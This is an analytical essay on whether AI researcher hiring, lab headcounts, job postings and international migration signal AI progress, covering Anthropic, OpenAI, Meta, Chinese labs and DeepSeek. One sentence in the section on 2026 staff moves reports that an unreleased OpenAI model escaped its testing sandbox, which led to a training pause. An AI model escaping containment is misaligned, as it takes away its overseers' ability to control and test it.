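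Akcigit and colleagues treat 2017 as a second breakpoint and link it to the transformer. This is only a coincidence in time, and a loose one. As many professors left in 2017 as in 2018, and some of those who left in 2017 must have accepted their jobs before the transformer paper appeared in June. Miserocchi and colleagues also found that the term "large language model" did not appear in AI conference papers until 2022. Companies that recruited in 2018 were probably thinking mostly of other uses of AI.

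Of the early signs, the outflow of researchers from universities to companies had the longest lead over ChatGPT, about a decade if one counts from 2012. But ChatGPT mainly marked the point when hundreds of millions of people began to use technology that researchers had developed over the previous years. A ten-year lead is also too long to help much in predicting dates.

### Was it already in the news?

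A skeptic would say that researchers' moves to companies only confirmed progress that was already public. The ImageNet result was public in 2012, and Hinton joined Google in 2013, so anyone who had read the paper already had better evidence than his change of employer.

The natural reply is that the movement began before 2012, and on this point the Census records are clear. The researcher counts in the study give these shares working in industry:

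| Period | AI researchers | All scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | 48% | 43% |
| Late 2000s | 53% | 47% |
| Early 2010s | 59% | 51% |
| Late 2010s | 65% | 54% |

The share among AI researchers rose by five or six points in each period, and by no more after the deep learning breakthrough than before it. About two-thirds of the early rise also occurred among scientists in general, so that part was not a sign of anything specific to AI. The rest, roughly two points per period, was already present in the 2000s and did not grow after the breakthrough.

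The yearly exit rate shows a similar pattern. Among AI academics of all ages, it rose from 1.4% at the start of the data to 2.2% in about 2010, and then to 3.4% by 2021. The rate grew by slightly more than half in each period. Some of the first increase was probably a recovery from the dot-com crash, since the records begin in 2001.

The professors who left early were not unusually influential either. Gofman and Jin measured the citations of the professors who left each year as a share of all AI professors' citations at the same universities. The share stayed at around 5% from 2005 to 2011 and reached almost 19% by 2018. If influential insiders had seen the breakthrough coming and moved early, the share should have risen before 2012. By Jurowetzki and colleagues' count, deep learning was also a negligible part of AI research at that time and made up about 30% of AI papers in 2019. Most people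 who left in the 2000s must therefore have been working on something else.

One better clue came in 2011, a year before the ImageNet result, when Google set up Google Brain, a team that trained large neural networks on about 16,000 processors. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, helped to start it while keeping his university post. Census records would have missed a move like his, because they classify people by their main job. A third of the professors in Gofman and Jin's count also kept part-time university posts. Academics disagree about whether such joint posts have since become rarer, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). An observer who knew about Ng's work at Google had early notice of deep learning that counting departures would not have given.

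The skeptic is therefore mostly right. Moves to companies did increase before 2012, but the increase was too general to point to deep learning, and the highly cited professors left later. By then, the ImageNet paper had already shown that deep learning could recognize objects in photographs. The salaries added evidence that rich companies expected to profit from it.

### A forecast from 2015

By 2015 attentive newspaper readers knew about Hinton, LeCun and DeepMind. That year Uber hired roughly 40 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics program, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. The obvious forecast was that more academics would leave universities, their pay would rise and companies would spend more on AI, and all three happened.

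The same reader would probably have misjudged what the technology would be used for. A count of recruits may show how much companies expect from a field, but not what the recruits will invent. The Uber hires pointed to self-driving cars, but Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Nobody could have predicted chatbots from the hiring in 2015, because the transformer did not yet exist.

A careful forecaster in 2015 also had reason to suspect a false alarm, because the one earlier wave of corporate AI hiring had ended badly. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) recounts that in the 1980s nearly every major US corporation had an AI group working on expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. Interest then collapsed, and by the 1990s companies associated AI with hype. Work interviewed twelve machine learning researchers in summer 2016 and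 found that they were still very conscious of this history. One compared neural networks to a newly discovered hammer and warned that "most things are not nails".

About 70% of the academics who left for industry stayed there for the next five years, although a forecaster might reasonably have expected many to return to their universities.

The systematic data came too late to serve as an early sign of faster AI progress. The AI Index published its count of departing professors in 2019, and the Census study appeared in March 2026, about five years after its last observations. In 2015, the available evidence was news stories and any data someone collected by hand from LinkedIn.

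### Researchers who stop publishing

Conference papers and journals are quicker to consult than Census records, but researchers tend to stop appearing in them after joining a company. Akcigit and colleagues measured this by comparing academics who moved to industry with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. Because both groups had chosen to change jobs, they were more alike than movers and stayers would be. Three years later, those in industry were earning 63% more than the comparison group, publishing about 65% fewer papers a year, and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year.

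Patents by the researchers who moved increased by 530%, but from only 0.06 a year, which implies about 0.4 a year after the move. That is too few to replace the missing papers. Patent offices also normally keep applications secret for 18 months.

Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar decline when they compared recruits to the six big firms with people who took tenure-track jobs. After five years, the recruits published 57% fewer papers overall, 46% fewer in AI and 65% fewer in the rest of computer science. The economists estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing as a result. They warn that this estimate could be too high if people publish more than usual just before a move in the hope of a job offer. The recruits also became relatively more likely to produce highly cited AI papers, so their published work gives a flattering and incomplete picture of what they do.

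Papers show a researcher's new employer only when she publishes again. The academics in the Census study published in about 65% of years before leaving their universities and, on these estimates, in about 35% afterwards. If each year were independent, 27% of them would publish nothing in their first three years at a company, compared with 4% at their earlier rate. The true share is probably above 27%, because people who publish nothing one year are likely to publish nothing the next.

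The resulting bias is large. Between the early 2000s and about 2020, industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%, while its share of AI researchers rose by 20 points. Jurowetzki and colleagues had to rely on papers and left out anyone whose publications covered less than five years or ended before 2015. They classified 89% of their researchers as purely academic. Their sample was worldwide, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable. But it would have left out a student who published twice, joined a company and never published again.

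Flyorov could learn something from missing papers in 1942 because physicists normally published. When an AI researcher joins a company and stops publishing, that is hardly evidence of a secret breakthrough, since most recruits publish less whatever they are working on. Many of the researchers who have moved between frontier labs since 2023 publish too rarely for their papers to show where they work, so tracking these moves requires job records or professional profiles.

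## Hiring by frontier AI labs, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who leave universities for AI companies tend to publish less, but the companies' growth is easier to follow. Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. OpenAI grew from 375 in February 2023 to about 4,500 in March 2026. These headcounts include all employees, from researchers to lawyers, so they are a better measure of the technology boom than of research.

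### The headcount series

The 2023 figures come from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, written for The Information. Anthropic disclosed its later figures in the October 2026 filing for its share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The figure of 4,500 for OpenAI and the target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 come from a *Financial Times* report that Reuters relayed but could not verify.

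The table sets these numbers beside Anthropic's revenue and computing costs, converted to yearly rates.

| Date | OpenAI headcount | Anthropic headcount | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 | – | – |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 | $41 million | $433 million |
| End of 2024 | – | 940 | $1 billion | – |
| Summer 2025 | – | 1,600 to 2,200 (estimate for September) | $5 billion (July) | – |
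| First half of 2026 | 4,500 (March) | – | $33 billion | $18 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | – | 5,300 | $68 billion | almost $40 billion |
| End of 2026 | 8,000 (reported target) | – | – | – |

The headcount estimate for September 2025 divides Anthropic's revenue by the revenue per employee given in its filing. Anthropic reported $1.4 million per employee for the year to that month, and its published revenue figures imply sales of roughly $2.2 billion to $3.1 billion over the same period.

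Anthropic's headcount grew 3.5-fold during 2023, about threefold over the following year, and about 2.7-fold per year after that. OpenAI's headcount slightly more than doubled each year between late 2023 and March 2026. OpenAI then reportedly planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 employees in nine months, but this would have continued almost exactly the same growth rate, so it was not a sign of faster hiring.

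It is unclear whether OpenAI came close to 8,000 employees, which would have required about 390 net hires a month. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a job-alert service, listed 749 open roles on August 21, so the number of net hires needed each month was about half the number of open roles. That is possible if one listing often leads to several hires.

Sources also disagree about how many people a lab employs. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* finds that market research firms often report higher counts than the press does, but the reason is unclear because the firms don't publish their methods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, aims to count full-time permanent staff and exclude part-time data contractors in its *AI companies* database. Its figures for Google DeepMind and OpenAI aren't comparable, because OpenAI directly employs many support staff whose counterparts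 at Google work outside DeepMind.

### What moved first

OpenAI's rapid hiring came after the technical advance of GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022. Six months later, it still had only 375 employees. It then doubled its headcount within the year, after ChatGPT had brought it millions of users and a large investment from Microsoft.

Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, puts Anthropic's 2023 revenue at $41 million, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts its spending on computing that year at $433 million. Investors were paying for staff and chips long before customers did. At that stage headcount grew before revenue, but mainly because it followed fundraising, which the press reported at the time.

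By 2025, hiring appeared to follow revenue growth, a change from earlier in the period. According to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $5 billion between January and July of that year. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Headcount grew only two- to threefold in the year to September 2026. Anthropic told investors that model and product launches had led customers to use more, which suggests that better models brought in revenue, which then paid for staff.

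Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and partly to the quality of OpenAI's competing model, Astra. If he is right, revenue responds to model quality within months. The slowdown could not have been predicted from Anthropic's headcount.

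Spending on computing didn't slow when revenue growth did. In the second quarter Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, up from about 40 cents in early 2025. That ratio implies it spent about $5.6 billion on computing that quarter. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion, so revenue per dollar fell to about $1.70. Labs commit to much of this spending in advance (Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion), so today's computing bill partly reflects what managers expected when they signed the contracts.

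Pay is a poor measure of headcount. Anthropic's personnel costs rose 486% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to $3.15 billion, but EconoTimes reports that $1.9 billion of the increase was stock-based compensation. Much of the rise probably reflects a higher share price, as with Silicon Valley wages in 2000.

None of this is a statistical test. Anthropic's series has five headcounts, one of them estimated, which is far too few for a Granger test. Epoch AI also notes that both companies' staff counts appear less often than their revenue figures.

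### What the careers pages revealed

Job postings are updated more often than headcounts and show what kind of people a company wants to hire. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, Epoch AI, 2026) analyzes the roles open at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
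|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| of which helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | – | 12% | – | 7% |

The growth in sales roles is a sign of diffusion. Companies hire engineers to install AI at banks and insurers only if they expect to sell it there. The two researchers infer that customers were struggling to make full use of the AI they had bought. More than half of each company's sales roles were in the United States, and most of the rest were in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

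But the share of sales roles rose by similar amounts at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it didn't show which company was about to grow faster. In the next quarter Anthropic's revenue more than doubled, while OpenAI was going through what The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* calls a period of slower growth.

A small share of research roles does not necessarily mean that a lab is hiring few researchers. OpenAI had about 700 openings in March, so 7% is about 50 research roles. The share can fall while the number of research roles rises, if sales roles rise faster. Labs also approach well-known researchers directly, without advertising. Denain and Hutcheson warn that postings describe the people a company is looking for, not the people it has. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and one listing might lead to ten hires or none.

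Job postings correspond only loosely to vacancies. In FirstIn's records for August 2026, OpenAI's oldest listing, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, was 3.2 years old, and one for an alignment researcher was two years old. FirstIn suggests that such roles are hard to fill or badly paid, but it is more likely that OpenAI keeps the listings up permanently and hires whenever it finds someone good. If so, the listings don't show how many people OpenAI hires in a given year.

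Denain and Hutcheson thought postings were most informative about new products. In March OpenAI had 15 openings for a portable consumer device and seven in robotics, which they read as heavy investment in hardware. By July, according to *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西, OpenAI had downgraded or closed a group of side projects that included AI hardware, video generation and AI for science, and was concentrating on business customers. The sales postings had correctly suggested this focus on business customers. The hardware postings accurately described what managers wanted in March, but the managers changed their minds within four months.

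A snapshot of job postings can't show when a company posts a role or takes it down, and companies delete old postings. Epoch AI has since built a daily archive of postings at OpenAI and Anthropic, last updated on November 25, 2026. With daily data, an analyst can count new listings each week, see how long each one lasts, and date a change in hiring to within days. So far the archive covers only these two companies during a single boom.

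### 1,604 postings in China

Job postings are more useful where companies disclose less. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examined openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026.

The best evidence concerned chips. In one posting, ByteDance sought someone to optimize its main system for running language models using CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, so it was clearly still using Nvidia chips. Another posting gave priority to applicants who knew the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon. The researchers concluded that the labs often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the first and most expensive stage of training large models. They call this a best guess, because a job description can show which chips a company uses but not how many it has. Similarly, postings at DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot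 showed that these start-ups were planning their own data centers, but not how large the centers would be.

The study also found that American labs asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience and Chinese labs for 1.6. However, the Chinese figure treats many postings that don't mention experience as requiring none. Among postings that give a number, the Chinese average is 3.4 years, so nearly half of the gap depends on how one counts the others. The researchers attribute the gap to the Chinese government pushing employers and universities towards campus recruitment, which is a simpler explanation than AI already doing the work of junior staff at American labs. About a fifth of the Chinese labs' engineering openings were for students or new graduates.

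### Meta's recruits and the moves of 2026

After its models had fallen behind, Meta hired Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, in mid-2025 to lead a new group, Superintelligence Labs. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Apple, and press reports put a few of the pay packages above $100 million. If researchers move to where they expect the next advance, these moves should have been an early sign that Meta would catch up.

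Meta's recruitment of researchers had not made it one of the leading labs by the end of 2026. Denain and Hutcheson's analysis of the leading labs, eight months after the recruitment, named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind but not Meta. In late 2026 the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Losing researchers did not visibly hold OpenAI back, and its annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to about $50 billion in November 2026. The recruitment was a correct sign that Meta would spend enormous sums on AI, but Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that in July 2025.

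The size of the pay packages helps to explain the failure. A researcher who accepts $100 million from Meta, unlike a professor who gives up tenure for a start-up, isn't making a sacrifice and doesn't need any particular opinion of the company's prospects. The offers were therefore better evidence of Zuckerberg's beliefs than of the researchers' beliefs.

In 2026 people moved between AI companies in several directions. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists a prominent researcher who left Meta's Superintelligence Labs for OpenAI. Three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's project to build data centers, left for Meta. If insiders had agreed on which company was ahead, most of the moves should have been towards it.

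In June, Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). A forecaster might have taken this as a sign that OpenAI's research was about to speed up. Astra impressed users that summer, but it was released so soon after Shazeer arrived that its development must have been well advanced by then. In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which the company was testing it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The escape, which Shazeer could not have known about when he accepted the job, probably affected OpenAI's pace that autumn more than his arrival did.

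Departures were also hard to interpret. Between April and July 2026, at least 11 senior people left OpenAI, including the heads of safety systems, video generation and AI for science. 智东西 attributes these exits to the decision to cut side projects, which would make them a lagging sign of a change in strategy. At least one person, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, left for health reasons.

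A forecast that the departures would hurt OpenAI's results looked wrong in the autumn but more plausible by December. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion. But its annualized revenue was then flat for two months, and its quarterly performance was almost 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Data from one company over two quarters can't separate the effect of the departures from the effects of the training pause and competition.

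### Do staff data predict company results?

Studies of many companies, such as Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu's work on employee departures and stock returns, give a more favorable picture. But an investor who holds hundreds of companies can profit from a small average effect even though some of them will do well despite many departures, while a forecaster watching two or three labs can't average out those exceptions. The employees in that study were also mostly unknown to the public, whereas star researchers' moves between AI labs are in the news within hours, so investors and rivals learn of them quickly.

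Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. Once its shares have traded for some years, researchers can use employment histories from professional profiles to test whether employee departures predict its share price.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues used online résumés and job postings to measure the share of each US company's employees who had AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation larger rise in that share was associated with roughly 20% more growth in sales, and with similar gains in employment and market value. The companies seem to have grown mainly by developing new products, and the gains were concentrated in companies that were already large.

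Companies that expect to grow may hire more of everyone, including AI specialists. To account for this, the economists looked at companies that had long recruited from universities that turned out to be strong in AI. Those companies could hire AI graduates more easily for reasons unrelated to their own prospects, and they also grew faster.

This is fairly good evidence that companies that use AI hire AI staff before they grow, so such hiring may be a leading indicator of diffusion. This evidence is harder to apply to the frontier labs. In 2010 most companies had almost no AI specialists, so hiring even a few distinguished the companies that were serious about the technology. Frontier labs such as OpenAI are already known to be serious about AI, so hiring data isn't needed to show it.

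### Would automation show up as fewer researchers?

Frontier labs say they intend to automate much of their own research. Mowshowitz reads this as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Yet Anthropic's headcount more than doubled in the year before it filed. A skeptic would conclude that the labs don't really expect automation soon, since nobody would hire thousands of people to do work that software will soon do.

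Most of the thousands of people at these labs aren't researchers. Judging by the March job postings, many sell AI and help customers use it, so hiring them is weak evidence of how soon AI will do research. Hiring is also easy to reverse, at least in the United States, where most employers can dismiss staff at short notice. Even a lab that expected to automate research in 2028 would gain from hiring a researcher who was useful for two years.

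A more basic reply is that automating part of a job can raise demand for the people who do the rest. The number of researchers a lab needs is:

$$\text{researchers} = \frac{\text{projects per year} \times \text{human hours per project}}{\text{hours each researcher works per year}}$$

Suppose a lab runs 100 projects a year. Each takes 2,000 human hours, of which 1,600 go to writing code and running experiments and 400 go to deciding what to try and checking the results. If a researcher works 2,000 hours a year, the lab needs 100 researchers. Once AI takes over the coding and the experiments, the lab needs only 20 researchers to run the same 100 projects. But because each project now takes a fifth of the human time, the lab may decide to run 800, which requires 160 researchers. Headcount has then risen 60%, although AI does four-fifths of the work on every project. When AI can also choose experiments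 and check results, the lab needs no researchers.

In this example, headcount rises only if the lab runs more than five times as many projects as before. Limited computing power may prevent that, because every experiment needs chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. But much of that spending goes to serving customers and to a few very large training runs. If chips limit the number of experiments, partial automation could reduce headcount immediately.

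*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath, Kwon and two colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the work of AI research and development. Metric 11 is the number and seniority of AI researchers on each team at frontier companies, and the variation in their performance. It excludes people who build products on existing models, as well as business, legal and marketing staff. The two companies' headcounts of 5,300 and 4,500 can't substitute for this metric because they don't show how many employees are researchers.

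According to Chan and colleagues, fewer researchers would suggest more automation, because a small group with AI help could do what used to take a large one. They say headcount could also change because of funding cycles, labor market conditions or changes of strategy. If OpenAI hired fewer people to train large models last autumn, its training pause, a change of strategy, is a better explanation than automation. Chan and colleagues also expect that under partial automation, headcount could stay high or even rise as long as research depends on something only people can do, such as setting its overall direction.

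Rising headcount alone is almost useless as evidence of how soon full automation will arrive. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a lab's research staff will grow next year if full automation is three years away, and a 95% chance if it is ten years away. The likelihood ratio is about 0.95, so seeing growth should barely change anyone's estimate. The combination of AI agent use and planned hiring observed in 2026 fits both timelines. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human work, in the same year that it planned to hire 3,500 people.

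Slower headcount growth at Anthropic would also not settle whether AI is doing its research, because growth has to slow at some point anyway. At its recent rate, the company would employ about 750,000 people by autumn 2031, more than almost any company today.

A fall in a lab's research staff would be stronger evidence of automation if the usual explanations were missing. A lab that cuts researchers while its revenue and computing budget are shrinking is probably short of money. If it cut them while both were growing fast and its models kept improving, automation would be the most natural explanation. But on this argument, the fall would come only after people had stopped being the bottleneck, so it would confirm automation rather than give early warning of it.

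Earlier signs might appear within the research staff. If AI automated coding first, a lab would advertise fewer mostly coding jobs and compete harder for people who choose experiments well. Chan and colleagues suggest watching for a widening performance gap between the best researchers and the rest, which could mean that AI tools are multiplying the output of those who use them well. Salaries, code contributions and computing budgets are possible measures of performance, but all three are poor indicators of who had the important idea.

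The labs' personnel departments already have most of the data. Chan and colleagues rate the metric as moderately to highly feasible but also moderately to highly sensitive, because publishing salaries would cause resentment and targets could reveal research plans. Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers from LinkedIn.

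## AI researchers crossing borders, 2019 to 2026

Professional profiles, conference papers and visa records also show which country a researcher works in, but they can give contradictory answers even to simple questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the United States is home to more AI talent than any other country. But City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites figures from the research company Digital Science showing that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. The Stanford comparison uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies researchers only outside China, so China could not have come first.

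Migration mostly changes where AI research happens. When a researcher moves from Beijing to San Francisco, the world has as many researchers as before, so even a perfect count of such moves would be weak evidence of AI acceleration. The count could still help predict which country's labs will improve fastest, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek provides a way to test that.

### Who counts as Chinese

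MacroPolo (2020), a Chicago think tank, launched the best-known count, the Global AI Talent Tracker. Its staff looked up where researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, had earned their first degrees, gone to graduate school and found work. The tracker uses the country of the first degree as a researcher's origin. That is easier to find than citizenship, but someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in California counts as American. If more Chinese families sent their children abroad for college, the tracker would show fewer researchers from China.

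The result also depends on how selective the count is. For papers at the 2018 conference, MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite work but about 25% of the work in a wider upper tier. The definition of China can matter too. At one global AI conference in 2026, the mainland's share of papers passed half only when Hong Kong's 7.7% was included, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026).

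The latest version of the tracker uses career histories from OpenReview, the website through which authors submit papers to NeurIPS. Stan (2026) notes in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that researchers enter these histories themselves. The histories indicate that 57% of NeurIPS 2025 authors earned their first degrees in China. City AM reports that *The Economist* found that half of the researchers presenting at the conference had begun their careers there. AI World, which analyzes conference papers by country, has since stopped relying on OpenReview registrations for affiliations and adopted a method it considers more robust.

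Broader databases have other problems. Zeki finds people through research papers, data repositories and new models, and counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, many times the number who publish at NeurIPS. Visa records cover everyone who needs a visa, but they don't distinguish leading AI researchers from other computer scientists, and people drop out of them when they become permanent residents.

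### Three rounds of the tracker

The first round used a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) give its results in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers the 2022 conference. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published the third round in September 2026 as the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

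| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Authors with first degrees from China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Authors with first degrees from the US | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Authors working in the US | 59% | 42 to 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27 to 28% | 41% |
| Chinese-educated authors working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

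The 2022 figures are ranges because two Carnegie publications give different numbers for the same conference, so a change of three or four points between rounds means little. The third round also replaced a random sample with about 10,000 authors, 40% of the total, whose full careers the researchers could trace. If Chinese authors fill in their OpenReview profiles more carefully than others, the 2025 figures exaggerate China's share. But such errors are far too small to explain China's gain of 30 points in six years.

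About half of China's gain since 2022 came from educating a larger share of all authors, and half from keeping a larger share of those it educated. Researchers educated and working in China rose from about 26% of all authors in 2022 (57% of the 46% educated in China, Carnegie's figure for that year) to 39% in 2025. If the share who stayed had remained at 57%, the 2025 figure would have been about 32%.

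The pandemic probably caused some of the earlier change. Between the first two rounds, the share of top researchers working outside their own country fell from 55% to 42% worldwide. The share of Indian-educated researchers working in India rose from almost zero in 2019 to a fifth in 2022. Part of the rise in researchers staying in China was therefore due to a general fall in mobility, and isn't evidence about Chinese AI in particular. But the rise continued after China reopened its borders in 2023, so the pandemic can't explain all of it.

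The number of AI researchers working in the United States can rise even as the US share falls. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, and if the number of authors grew in proportion, the number working in the United States rose by at least 60%. US organizations also came to depend more on graduates of Chinese universities, who made up 38% of their top AI researchers in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Carnegie found that this share had risen by four points by 2025. The growth of the conference also makes its authors a less exclusive group, so Carnegie's description of these 25,677 people as the "Navy Seals" of the field is generous.

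### Moves that happened years ago

Carnegie reports that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These are probably totals built up over whole careers rather than one year's migration, so someone who left Beijing in 2005 would count as much as someone who left last year. The US share of the authors' workplaces is 21 points higher than its share of their first degrees, and 21% of slightly more than 10,000 authors is about 2,145.

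*In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that for every American-educated researcher in China there were 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. China has introduced a visa for scientists and large research grants in the past two years, but the ratio mostly reflects older moves and would hardly show their effect yet.

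The AI Index measures recent moves. Its authors subtract the researchers who leave a country from those who arrive, and average the result over 12 months. The US gain fell from 324.6 a month in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025, or from about 3,900 people a year to about 300. (The report doesn't call these monthly figures, but the values it gives for 2025 are all multiples of one-twelfth, as an average of monthly counts would be.)

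Stanford HAI's summary describes this as an 89% drop since 2017 in the number of researchers moving to the United States, but the figure is net, so it can also fall because more people leave. Zeki's data also leave out China, the largest foreign source of American AI researchers. The latest years may look worse than they were if new arrivals enter the database only after they publish. In any case, the inflow fell by 92% from its peak during three years in which American labs' models improved enormously, so a forecaster who took it as a sign of American AI progress would have been badly wrong.

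### Did anyone see DeepSeek coming?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. By February it had briefly matched the best American model, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The tracker's second round had already recorded the growth in China's supply of researchers, which in principle could have been an early sign of this progress.

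The conference it covered took place in December 2022, 25 months before R1. But the findings didn't reach the general press until March 2024, in a *New York Times* report reproduced by OODA Loop and an article by MIT Technology Review (2024). That left about ten months of usable warning before R1.

MacroPolo observed that China had expanded its pool of researchers to meet the needs of its own AI industry, and the *Times* reported that China was pulling ahead in producing scientists. MacroPolo did not use the data to forecast how good Chinese models would become. If anyone else used it to forecast a Chinese model at the level of R1, the forecast did not become well known. Few investors can have expected such a model, since R1 shook the stock market.

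The same kind of data had earlier supported the opposite view. MacroPolo (2019) estimated that of 2,800 Chinese researchers with papers at NeurIPS over the previous decade, about three-quarters were working outside China, 85% of them in the United States. That year MIT Technology Review ran the headline *China's path to AI domination has a problem*, referring to brain drain. Both readings were reasonable, because China was producing many more researchers but losing most of them, and a forecaster had to guess which fact would matter more.

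A forecaster in 2024 who extended the trend from 2019 to 2022 would have predicted that by 2025 China would employ 45% of top researchers and the United States 25%. The actual figures were 41% and 34%, so she would have been right that China would overtake the United States. If she had also inferred that Chinese models would come close to the best American ones, that would have been correct too. But she would have been wrong to expect the country with more top researchers to have the best models, since Anthropic's best model was still 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals in March 2026.

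She also had better evidence in DeepSeek's first paper, which was public in January 2024, two months before the press reported the tracker's results. The ImageNet paper in 2012 was likewise public before most people noticed researchers moving. A count of conference authors could not have distinguished DeepSeek from other Chinese companies.

### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could find, 111 (55%) had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, most for a single year. An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) added two papers and found nearly the same share, 53.5% of 271 people.

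The result fits the tracker's picture of a country that trains its own researchers, but the data have errors. The study used OpenAlex, a catalog of research papers that can mix up people who share a name. The study places 15 DeepSeek authors in the United States in 2025, at employers that include Boston Children's Hospital. It also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among people who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he is known to have built his career in China. Such errors add foreign jobs that people never had, so the share who never left China is probably higher than the study found. But OpenAlex would not show that a student had gone abroad if the student published nothing there.

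Some of the people credited on DeepSeek's papers are not researchers. The paper on V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, lists 197 authors, of whom 30 worked on labeling data and 17 on business and compliance. The 31 people who appear on all the papers probably matter most. Only ten of them have purely Chinese careers in the updated data, so "homegrown" describes DeepSeek's staff as a whole better than its core team.

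Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States fails to keep the Chinese researchers it trains. Their data can't show this, because they started with people who had worked for DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Chinese researchers who stayed in America are mostly at places like Google and Stanford, and would not appear on a DeepSeek paper.

Measuring how many researchers leave the United States requires following people who start there. Sheehan and Zhuang followed the 100 Chinese-educated researchers in the 2019 sample who were then at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. A study in CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* found a similar rate among Chinese nationals with American AI doctorates. Through 2018, nine in ten stayed for at least five years.

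The main change, therefore, has been that more Chinese graduates never leave China, while few of those who settled in America go back. Individual returnees can still be important. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, took his PhD at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot, whose Kimi models are among the best open-weight models. His return would be only 1% of the sample in a count that weights every researcher equally.

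Zegart and Johnston call DeepSeek an "early-warning indicator" of the importance of human capital. They published in April 2025, three months after R1's release, so their analysis gave no advance warning of it. They also had no comparison group, and an unsuccessful Chinese lab might have just as many authors who trained in China.

### Researchers without chips
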